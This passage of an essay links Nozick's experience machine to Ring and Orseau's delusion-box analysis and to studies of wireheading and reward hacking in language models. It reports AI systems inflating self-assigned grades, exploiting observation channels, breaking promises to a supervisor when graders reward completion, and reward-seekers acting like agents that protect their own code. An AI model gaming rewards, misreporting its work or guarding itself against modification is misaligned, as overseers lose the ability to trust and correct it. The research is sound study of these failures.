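Rowland offered only two answers, so a hedonist who thought the lives equally good had no box to tick. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. People who didn't care should also have split about evenly between the two answers, but only eight people chose the machine. Seven of those eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or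 more pleasant.

This is a fairly good defence against the charge that most of these people were indifferent. The freebie problem remains, though, since Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people's choices in comparisons like this are partly moral judgements, since only the person in reality contributes to the world.

### Philosophers and lay people

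One reply to these studies is that untrained people are poor judges of thought experiments, and that philosophers' intuitions should count for more because philosophers have learned to ignore irrelevant details. Guido Löhr (2019) tested this claim by giving several versions of the case to philosophers and lay people.

The philosophers also answered inconsistently across versions, only slightly less so than the lay people. Among those who chose reality, Löhr found imaginative failures in the explanations of 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people. One philosopher, for example, wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* adds that philosophers may have their own bias, because their textbooks have long presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism.

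Löhr's results count against giving philosophers special authority about the experience machine, but they don't show that everyone's answers are confused. Some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. These answers are compatible if the people are attached to their own friends and know nothing about the stranger's. Löhr also admits that his sorting of explanations is rough. A man who answers that he doesn't want to make his girlfriend sad has misread a question about his own well-being, but he has clearly said what he wants.

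On Bramble's reading of Nozick, surveys of what people would choose are irrelevant to the argument. Bramble says that most people still judge plugging in to be less than best when they think about a machine that works perfectly. But when Weijers asked whether a machine that always works would be best for someone named Boris, a small majority chose the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists cite results like this to deny that an intuition against hedonism is widespread. Rowland's result makes that denial hard to accept in full. Many people seem to share a weaker intuition that reality counts for something, without agreeing that it outweighs a much happier life.

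### Newer evidence

The most useful recent experiment, Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, doesn't use an experience machine. Participants instead chose on behalf of another person whose beliefs differed from the truth. 42% treated that person's welfare as independent of the person's beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% cared about both the beliefs and the truth.

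This design avoids several problems with the earlier surveys. Participants don't have to imagine floating in a tank, and they have no familiar life of their own to protect. In total, 71% gave some weight to facts that the other person didn't know. It is just as important that more than a fifth appear to have given such facts no weight.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion make people reluctant to plug in. He also points to people who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world. Mousa makes a similar comparison with people who have AI companions, one of whom wrote that the companion "has been treating me like no other person has ever treated me". These cases show that people can become attached to something artificial, but they are weaker evidence about the experience machine because these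 people know they are dealing with software and can turn it off.

Attitudes may shift as the technology becomes familiar. Weijers expects people to care less over time about whether something is virtual, and his 2018 data give this some support. Each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 37% lower odds of refusing the machine. People who had felt depressed during the past week were also more likely to accept. But Weijers calls this part of his analysis "fishing" because he tried many possible predictors without correcting for their number. Interest in virtual reality also didn't predict the answers in the version where friends and family had gone.

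### What the answers can support

Silverstein's objection also applies to surveys, which can't show that contact with reality is good for people. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the more careful argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. Every other explanation for part of the refusal to plug in weakens that argument. Weijers thinks his story about Boris isn't strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

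For observation-based utilities, however, the question is what people prefer, so some of the apparent distortions are relevant evidence. A person who stays out of the machine to look after a child wants something to be true of the child. Someone who wants to keep their real friends, or who thinks a life should contribute to the world, also cares about more than their own observations. These reasons are poor support for a conclusion about the person's own well-being, but they are good examples of preferences that go beyond observations. Only fear that the machine will break down, disbelief in the scenario and inertia still need to be set aside.

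Hypothetical answers are imperfect evidence even of preferences. Smith objects that people filling in a survey can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* replies that a calm reader may judge more rationally. That reply is reasonable if we want to know what is valuable, but less convincing if we want to know what people would choose. The large differences in answers between versions also suggest that many people have no settled rate at which they would trade happiness for reality.

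Rowland's and Arrieta Zefferino's results are still hard to explain if everyone's values depend only on observations. A general theory of what values refer to has to allow for people who care about facts they will never learn and for the minority who don't.

People who choose reality for Boris care about a difference that he can never detect, but the scientists running the machine can see the tank, and respondents know from the survey which life is real. Nobody asked respondents whether they would still care if no one, inside or outside the machine, could ever detect the difference.

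## The delusion box results for reinforcement learners

The surveys had to infer what people value from what they said they would choose. With an artificial agent, a theorist can instead write down a utility function and work out what an ideal agent with that function would do. Ring and Orseau did this in 2011 for four kinds of agent, all able to rewrite their own observations, and concluded that three of the four would do so.

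### How the box works

Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, so an agent's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs. The agent gives each program $q$ a prior probability $\rho(q)$. It keeps a program as long as that program would have produced the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. The total prior probability of the programs that remain after a history $h$ is $\rho(h)$, which shrinks as the agent learns.

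The agent plans by looking ahead. At time $t$, it calculates the value of a history as follows:

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao).$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility of the history, $|h|$ is its length, and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to the step at which the history ends. The left-hand equation adds the utility of that step to the value of the best next action. The right-hand equation averages over the observations that might follow an action. This calculation, like AIXI's, need not be one that a real computer could carry out.

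The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and sends back an observation $o^e_t$. The box then runs the program $d_t$ on this observation, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

For the plant's keeper, $a^e_t$ would open or close the tap, and $d_t$ would be a filter over the window. A filter that turns every colour green does not help the plant. At the start, $d$ leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment never receives $d$ as input.

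The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the existence of a box whatever probability their argument requires. Their results therefore show what an agent does once it believes the box exists, not how likely it is to discover one. They use the box to represent any shortcut an agent might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

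The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in which future steps they care about.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with half the weight at each further step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
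| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so it rises as the agent rules out more programs | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The reward-seeker is an ideal version of a *reinforcement learner*, a program that learns by trial and error to get a numerical reward. Each of its observations includes the reward $r_t$, so $o_t = \langle \tilde{o}_t, r_t \rangle$, where $\tilde{o}_t$ is everything else it observes. The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, and its utility function depends only on whether its observations indicate that it has reached the goal.

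### When the reward-seeker uses the box

Suppose the reward-seeker is deciding whether to program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P(DB)$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but goes unused.

If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 per step. If there is no box, the attempt might bring nothing. The value of trying is therefore at least $P(DB)$. An agent that doesn't try gets $\bar{r}$ if the box exists, and it can get at most 1 if there is no box. The value of not trying is therefore at most

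$$P(DB)\,\bar{r} + (1 - P(DB)) = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar{r}).$$

The agent must prefer the box once the least it can expect from trying is greater than the most it can expect from not trying:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar{r}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that there is one, since $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. An agent that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure, since $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. An agent that already does well needs to be surer because it has less to gain from the box.

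Ring and Orseau say only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, because both bounds are biased against the box. They assume that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum reward. If honest work earns $\bar{r}$ whether or not there is a box, the agent switches once $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar{r}$, which is 50% in one example and 90% in the other. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any $P(DB)$ above zero would be enough, provided that $\bar{r}$ is less than 1.

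The goal-seeker may need very little confidence, because it prefers to reach its goal early. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions it would take to reach the goal by real work. By the same kind of comparison, the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - l}.$$

Suppose the keeper's goal is to see a flower, and growing one takes ten days. A single fake observation of a flower would satisfy the goal. The keeper will use the box by the time its probability reaches $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. If faking the observations took as long as growing the flower, the threshold would be 1, and the keeper would have no reason under this argument to use the box.

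The argument about the prediction-seeker depends on the agent learning that the box exists long before it understands the world. An ideal predictor makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ mistakes before it settles on the program $q$, because each mistake rules out at least half of what it still considered possible. "There is a box" is much less specific than a full description of the true environment, so it starts with a higher probability and takes fewer mistakes to learn. If the claim starts at $2^{-10}$ and the true environment at $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes about 10 mistakes before it is convinced the box exists and about 1,000 before it understands the world. Once it is convinced, it can program the box to send a sequence it can predict perfectly.

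### Why some agents blind themselves

The reward-seeker can get full reward by changing only one part of its observation. It can program the box to replace $r_t$ with 1 and leave $\tilde{o}_t$ unchanged. A reward-seeking keeper that did this would see a brown plant and a reward of 1, and it would know that the plant was dead.

The goal-seeker can't generally do this because its utility function depends on the observations themselves. If its goal is about flowers, the box has to show it flowers, so it no longer sees what is actually there. The prediction-seeker also has to replace whatever it can't predict, which in a complicated world is nearly everything. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, but note that it keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. They think the two agents that blind themselves are more like human drug users.

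The knowledge-seeker has a reason to leave the box alone. Suppose the programs that contain a box have a total prior probability of 0.01, and the true environment has a prior probability of one in a billion. If the agent programs the box to send a fixed sequence, every program that contains a box predicts that sequence equally well. Watching that sequence can rule out the programs without a box, but it can't bring $\rho(h)$ below 0.01. Observations from the inner environment can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards one in a billion, so the agent does better by looking at the world.

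This argument covers only an optimal version of the knowledge-seeker, which already knows the true environment when it plans but still scores itself by how much a learner would have ruled out. Ring and Orseau *expect* the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They also say only that the optimal agent won't *consistently* use the box, which leaves room for occasional use.

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box without caring about plants. Its utility depends on its actions as well as its observations, so it can treat a green window that comes from the world differently from one it programmed itself. An elaborate illusion created by somebody else could still occupy it forever. So could noise, because Ring and Orseau's agent looks for the inputs it finds hardest to predict. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment on a similar weakness. Burda and colleagues gave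 a surprise-seeking agent a noisy television and an action that changed the channel, and the television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most are not rigorous enough to be theorems. The result for the reward-seeker comes closest to a theorem, because it relies only on the two bounds and the assumption that the agent believes in the box.

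### Agents that can die

So far, the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place each agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compare the four agents with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

In a simple case, the optimal reward-seeker is equivalent to the survival agent. The environment can leave the reward-seeker's code alone or replace it with a simpleton that always sets its inputs to 0. While the original code is running, it can use the box to set its reward to 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function. Ring and Orseau think this holds more generally, and that real reward-seekers with access to a box could behave just like survival agents "under reasonable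 circumstances". The survival agent may stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action would briefly delete its code, it may never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

Agents that blind themselves may lose information about the world that they need to survive. A goal-seeker might first try to make it safe to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Survival is necessary but not sufficient for the knowledge-seeker, because an agent with intact code can still fail to learn anything new.

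### Wireheading in trained models

Researchers often call this behaviour *wireheading*. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of looking for food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. A wireheading agent does this by interfering with the measurement of its reward.

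Two small worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of safety tests, illustrate the distinction. In one, a boat gets a reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can go back and forth over one arrow and never finish a lap. The boat really does cross the arrow, but crossings are a poor measure of racing. In the other, an agent gets a reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can walk round and water the plants, or it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered while they all dry out. Leike and colleagues treat the bucket as an example of the delusion box problem. They also point out that the task is hard because the agent has no obvious way to tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant.

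They write that Ring and Orseau showed any reinforcement learner to be vulnerable to the delusion box. Ring and Orseau made a weaker claim, about ideal agents that already believe in the box. A real program might never find the bucket, or might find it and not understand what it does.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and ran each of four language models through 100 episodes of each world. The observed score counts the tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

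| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with the models exploiting the observation channel. But even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available reward, so it can't have spent most of its time under the bucket. The prompts also left out the goal and the rewards so that the models wouldn't recognise the test. Some of the models may have wandered into the bucket without knowing it would raise their scores.

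One high score from the same experiments is easy to misread. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, but when the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an item to collect. They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds, and this widened the gap between observed and hidden scores. The tomato garden was not one of the four, so the training result is evidence about reward hacking in general, not about the bucket.

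Africa and Ting reproduced the delusion box more closely by letting models write their own rewards. They first prove a result about when manipulation is the best policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action $a_w$ earns a reward of 1 in every state. Every action that works on the task has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

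An agent that always chooses $a_w$ earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the most that any agent can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is above zero, so the optimal agent chooses $a_w$ every time. This is similar to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker when $P(DB) = 1$, since it then uses the box for any $\bar{r}$ below 1.

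Africa and Ting tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- In *Control*, the reward came from an external check of the answer.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the external check.
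- In *Selfgrade*, the grade that the model gave itself was the reward.

*Honest* and *Selfgrade* used the same prompts, so the only difference was whether the grade had any effect on the reward.

When Llama summarised articles under *Selfgrade*, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under *Control*, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 under *Selfgrade* and about 0.55 under *Honest*, where a high grade brought no reward. The link between grades and rewards therefore seems to account for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. Some of that apparent overconfidence may come from the accuracy measure, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A decent summary in different words would score badly even if it deserved a high grade.

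The results also differed between tasks. Under *Honest*, there was almost no inflation in arithmetic or the film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades under *Selfgrade* but still got about 75% of the sums right. This fits the theory, because a model can give a good answer and a perfect grade in the same step. Once the grade is always 1, the reward favours neither good answers nor bad ones, so it didn't stop Llama's summaries from getting worse.

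Metoyer's experiment gives a reason not to read such results as confirming that agents do what their utility functions recommend. He trained small programs to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gave them an extra reward modelled on hunger. Each program has three needs, which start at 0.5 and grow over time. Its *drive* $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and any fall in $D$ counts as reward. An easy extra action resets all three needs to zero.

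Pressing this reset button can't earn much. Without discounting, the rewards from relieving needs add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T,$$

which can't be more than the starting drive, $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. A program that completes the task also gets a reward for that. In the settings with the reset button, Metoyer found ways to finish the task with a total of at least 1.46 in all 200 layouts he checked for each environment. The best of them pressed the button once or twice and then went to the goal.

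The trained programs did much worse than this. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task. With the button, only 2 of 80 did, and the programs' behaviour remained close to random. In a second environment, adding the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in every run in the first environment. Finishing the task was always the best choice under the utility function, so the failure came from the learning process. Ring and Orseau's argument can't predict this kind of failure, because their agents always find the best plan.

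### Whether a trained agent values its reward

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker values reward by definition. A program trained with rewards might value something else, as Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. He thinks training will not usually produce an agent whose main aim is reward.

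His argument begins with what reward does to a program during training. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat the kind of decision that led to it, which was probably a decision about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because plans about the button never led to a reward. It may even have a reason not to, since a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish could foresee that pressing the button would change its habits and leave the rubbish on the floor.

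Turner answers the objection that training selects for programs that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot gets a reward only for binning rubbish, training can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants the rubbish in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants without producing animals that care mainly about that.

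Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't settle the matter either, because they assume a program that explores every option thoroughly enough, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward channel, because it is designed to maximise reward, but he doubts that realistic training produces anything like AIXI.

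Turner's argument is about *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a program directly so that it repeats whatever earned a high reward. Both Africa and Ting and Metoyer used methods of this kind, but their results don't contradict him, because their programs could manipulate the reward from the start of training. Turner agrees that a program that presses the button early on will learn to press it more, which is why he recommends keeping the button away from it. Llama may have learned only to write high grades, without having any aim concerning reward. The reward in this experiment was a number that the training procedure used to adjust the model, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent receives its reward as part of every observation.

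One way to test whether a model is following the reward is to change what it believes will be rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grading program rewards finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grading program rewards honesty, while the leadership wants tasks finished.

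Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The later versions were again more likely to choose the style the grader rewards, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

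This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a high score, because a model that had only learned to finish tasks would not be expected to change its behaviour when the grader's preferences changed. It also bears on a case that Turner acknowledged he had not analysed, in which reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so thoughts about them can be present when reinforcement learning begins.

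But the test doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, even if it wants approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that wants approval for its own sake can act the same as one that wants it as a means, as long as somebody is grading them.

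The result also doesn't show what these models would do with a delusion box. The grader's verdict exists outside the model, so a delusion box could show the model a perfect grade without changing the verdict. That fake grade would satisfy a model that only wanted to *see* a perfect grade, but not one that wanted the grader to approve of its work.

### The box and the machine

Ring and Orseau assume a utility function and work out what the agent will do, whereas Nozick asks readers to judge a life and then argues about what has value. The two arguments can therefore fail for different reasons. To refute Ring and Orseau's claim about the reward-seeker, one would have to show that an ideal agent with that utility function does not use the box. Finding that most people would refuse to plug into the experience machine would not refute it. Likewise, a language model inflating its grades is not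 evidence about whether Polly's life was worse than Molly's.

Ring and Orseau also object for a different reason than Nozick does. They call the agent's use of the box undesirable because its designers wanted something else, though from its own point of view the agent is doing its job. Their objection can be a reason not to build such an agent, or to define its utility on its model of the world instead, as Bill Hibbard proposed, but it doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake. Nozick thinks that people in the tank miss something that matters, whatever they want.

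An agent that uses the delusion box need not be deluded. Its history includes every program it has sent to the box, so it knows what it has done, unlike people in Nozick's tank. The reward-seeker can also keep observing the world accurately, and in this respect it is more like someone who takes Hindriks and Douven's experience pill than someone in the tank. Nozick's complaint about false beliefs would apply more naturally to the agents that blind themselves, although even they know that they programmed the box.

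Nozick also tells readers to ignore who would keep the machines running. But if the environment can damage the agent, as Ring and Orseau allow, the reward-seeker would work hard in the real world to protect itself and its box, and would care about nothing else there. A person who felt the same way about the tank would have to guard it, and couldn't do that while floating inside.

For both the reward-seeker and an experientialist about the good life, value depends only on the stream of observations or experiences received. Ring and Orseau assume this of an agent and derive that it is indifferent to the inner environment. Nozick starts from the fact that people are unwilling to be indifferent in this way, and concludes that the assumption is false of them.

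## Valuing observations and valuing predictive states

An agent that values only the observations it receives has no reason to take a filter off its window. Another agent might care about what it *would* see without the filter, even if it never takes it off. A predictive utility can represent this attitude. The two agents accept different illusions, but they are easy to confuse because both agents' values refer only to observations.

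### Grouping situations by their predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), describe the state of a system by what would happen in experiments on it. Following the computer scientists Rivest and Schapire, they call each experiment a *test*. A test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow them:

$$q = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots a_k o_k.$$

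The prediction for a test is the probability that these observations occur, in this order, if the agent takes these actions from its present situation $x$:

$$p(q \mid x) = \Pr(o_1, \ldots, o_k \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_k).$$

The situation $x$ can be a hidden state or a history. For a history, the prediction is the average of the predictions for the hidden states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each state. Suppose the plant's keeper is 80% sure that the plant is alive, and the window shows green 90% of the time for a living plant and 10% of the time for a dead one. The prediction for "look and see green" is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

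Two situations $x$ and $y$ belong to the same *predictive state* if $p(q \mid x) = p(q \mid y)$ for every test $q$. Predictions then also match for plans in which the agent reacts to what it sees, because the predictions for all tests determine the probability of each course of events under any plan.

An example from Littman and colleagues shows why the definition has to include every test. A system has five positions in a row. The action *float* moves the system one step left or right at random, or leaves it in place if that step would run off the end. The action *reset* moves it to the far right. The agent observes a 1 if it resets the system when the system is already at the far right, and a 0 otherwise.

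After a reset, the probability that another reset would show a 1 is 1. After one float it is 0.5, and after two floats it is still 0.5, so this prediction alone can't distinguish one float from two. A longer prediction shows that the predictive states differ. If the agent floats once more and then resets, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 if it had floated once before and 0.375 if it had floated twice.

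The physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield use almost the same idea in *Computational Mechanics* (1999). They put two histories into the same *causal state* if both give the same probabilities for all future observations. No agent acts on the processes they study. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the definition to systems with inputs by comparing the probabilities of future outputs for each sequence of future inputs. If the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are its observations, these causal states are the predictive states of its histories.

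### In what sense predictive states are minimal

Suppose an agent wants to forget as much of its history as it can without predicting worse. It can treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictive state, because their differences don't affect what it will observe. If it treats histories that lead to different predictive states as the same, it will get the probability of some test wrong.

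Shalizi and Crutchfield prove a precise version of this for processes without actions. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must split the causal states into smaller pieces, except for histories of probability zero. Causal states are therefore the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about the future. *What Is a Macrostate* uses this result to decide which large-scale descriptions of a physical system are best.

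Their measure of memory is the entropy of the groups,

$$C = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of being in group $i$. If there are two equally likely causal states, the agent needs 1 bit to remember which one it is in. Suppose it also records whether its very first observation was green, and this was a fair coin toss that no longer affects any prediction. The agent now needs 2 bits and predicts no better. Causal states have the lowest entropy of all groupings that predict perfectly, and no other grouping does as well, again leaving aside histories of probability zero. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) still describes their minimality in this way, as the least stored information.

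When the agent can act, the entropy also depends on how it behaves. The grouping into causal states stays the same, but according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, different inputs can make a system spend different shares of its time in each state.

Even the coarsest grouping of histories can have infinitely many groups. The system with five positions has infinitely many predictive states, because every further float after a reset changes the predictions for some test. A predictive state records the agent's uncertainty about the position, which can take more values than the position itself.

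An agent can still store an infinite set of predictive states by keeping a few predictions and calculating the others. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes an infinite table with a row for each history, a column for each test and a prediction in each cell. The rank of this table is the smallest number of tests whose predictions give all the others by weighted sums. Littman and colleagues show that the rank is never greater than the number of hidden states in the smallest hidden-state model. The rank is five for the system with five positions, though they note that two tests are enough if the agent may use more complicated calculations. The saving over hidden-state models can be much larger, because some systems have a table of rank three but no model with finitely many hidden states reproduces them.

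All of these results are about prediction. Littman and colleagues leave rewards out of their model because they want to predict a system rather than control it. Minimality is a good reason to use predictive states for forecasting, but it does not by itself show that an agent should value two situations equally whenever they lead to the same predictions.

### The case against valuing what no test can reveal

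Vanessa Kosoy gives such an argument in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. She imagines an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. The world starts in a state worth ½. Afterwards, one action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which and cannot find out from its observations.

Suppose the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. Whatever it does, it expects a total value of

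$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 5.$$

An agent that knew the truth from the start would get $\tfrac{1}{2} + (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 9.5$. No amount of experience narrows this gap. Kosoy compares the agent to somebody who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. Alice's case is different because somebody can check on the people her donation helps.

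She concludes that rewards should depend on states defined by the observable consequences of the agent's actions, which she calls *instrumental states*, rather than on states that are only labels in a model. Each instrumental state corresponds to one predictive state.

The argument shows that an agent cannot *learn* to pursue a goal that no observation bears on. It doesn't show that such a goal is incoherent or that anything is wrong with having it. Kosoy herself says that one could allow rewards for such goals by giving up the requirement that the agent can learn to do well, and she considers doing so for rewards after the agent's death.

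Predictive states also cannot express some ordinary goals. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, give the example of an agent in a five-cell corridor that has to pick up a load at one end, put it down at the other and go back for more. It can observe whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or somewhere in between, but it never observes whether it is carrying anything.

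The system has ten hidden states, since the agent can be in any of five cells with or without a load. But the load doesn't affect what the agent will observe, so predictions distinguish only the five cells. The agent should get a reward for arriving at the unloading end only if it has a load, but a predictive utility has to value arriving with and without a load equally.

Baisero and Amato also compute the weighted sum of predictions that best approximates the true rewards. In this corridor, the approximation gives each cell the average of its reward with a load and its reward without one. The agent then gets half a reward at an end of the corridor whether or not it has done any work, so it has no reason to cross to the other side. The same flaw affects many standard test problems from a public collection. To remedy this, they extend the representation to also track rewards the agent cannot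 see.

Kosoy treats the loss of these goals as an advantage, while Baisero and Amato treat it as a defect. They disagree less than this suggests, because their agents start with different knowledge. Baisero and Amato's agent, in the corridor, already has a correct model. If it remembers visiting the loading end, it can infer that it is carrying a load without observing the load. Kosoy's agent, which has only one observation, has no such model, and nothing it sees could give it one. Kosoy's argument is therefore strong for an agent that has to learn everything from its observations, but weaker for one that has another reason to trust its model.

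### Why values have to respect probability mixtures

Grouping situations by their predictions also limits how an agent can value uncertain situations. Suppose the plant's room has two windows, and the keeper may look through only one of them, once. A predictive state is then a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of seeing green through the left and right windows, respectively. These states form a square, as Kosoy notes for any single choice between two actions with two possible observations.

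If a coin toss decides whether both windows will be green or both brown, the predictive state is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The predictive state is also $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ if the toss instead decides which window will be green and which brown. The keeper can't tell these arrangements apart, because that would require looking through both windows.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $R$ is a predictive utility, both arrangements must have the same value, so

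$$\tfrac12 R(1,1) + \tfrac12 R(0,0) = R(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) = \tfrac12 R(1,0) + \tfrac12 R(0,1).$$

A keeper who wants the windows to match cannot satisfy this equation. If a matching pair is worth 1 and any other pair is worth 0, the left side equals 1 and the right side equals 0. The keeper can still want green windows, and can care more about one window than the other. If the keeper could look through both windows, a test could check whether they match, so the keeper could also want them to match.

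Kosoy therefore requires the value function to be *affine*, meaning that the value of a mixture of predictive states equals the weighted average of the states' values. Otherwise, the agent's preferences would depend on how its model split one set of predictions into possibilities, and no test could show which split was right.

She also requires the function to be continuous. Roughly, this means that two situations must have nearly the same value if their predictions agree for a very long time. A keeper cannot give a value of 1 to a window that stays green forever and 0 to every window that ever turns brown, because a window can stay green for any number of days before turning brown, and every test that ends before then gives the same results as it would for a window that stays green forever.

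### Values as the payoff of an experiment

These two requirements lead to the main result about predictive utilities. An *experiment*, in this context, is a plan $\pi$ for acting and observing that is certain to end in any environment, together with a payoff $r(h)$ that depends on the record $h$ of what happened during it. The payoffs have to stay within fixed bounds. The average payoff of the experiment, starting from situation $x$, is

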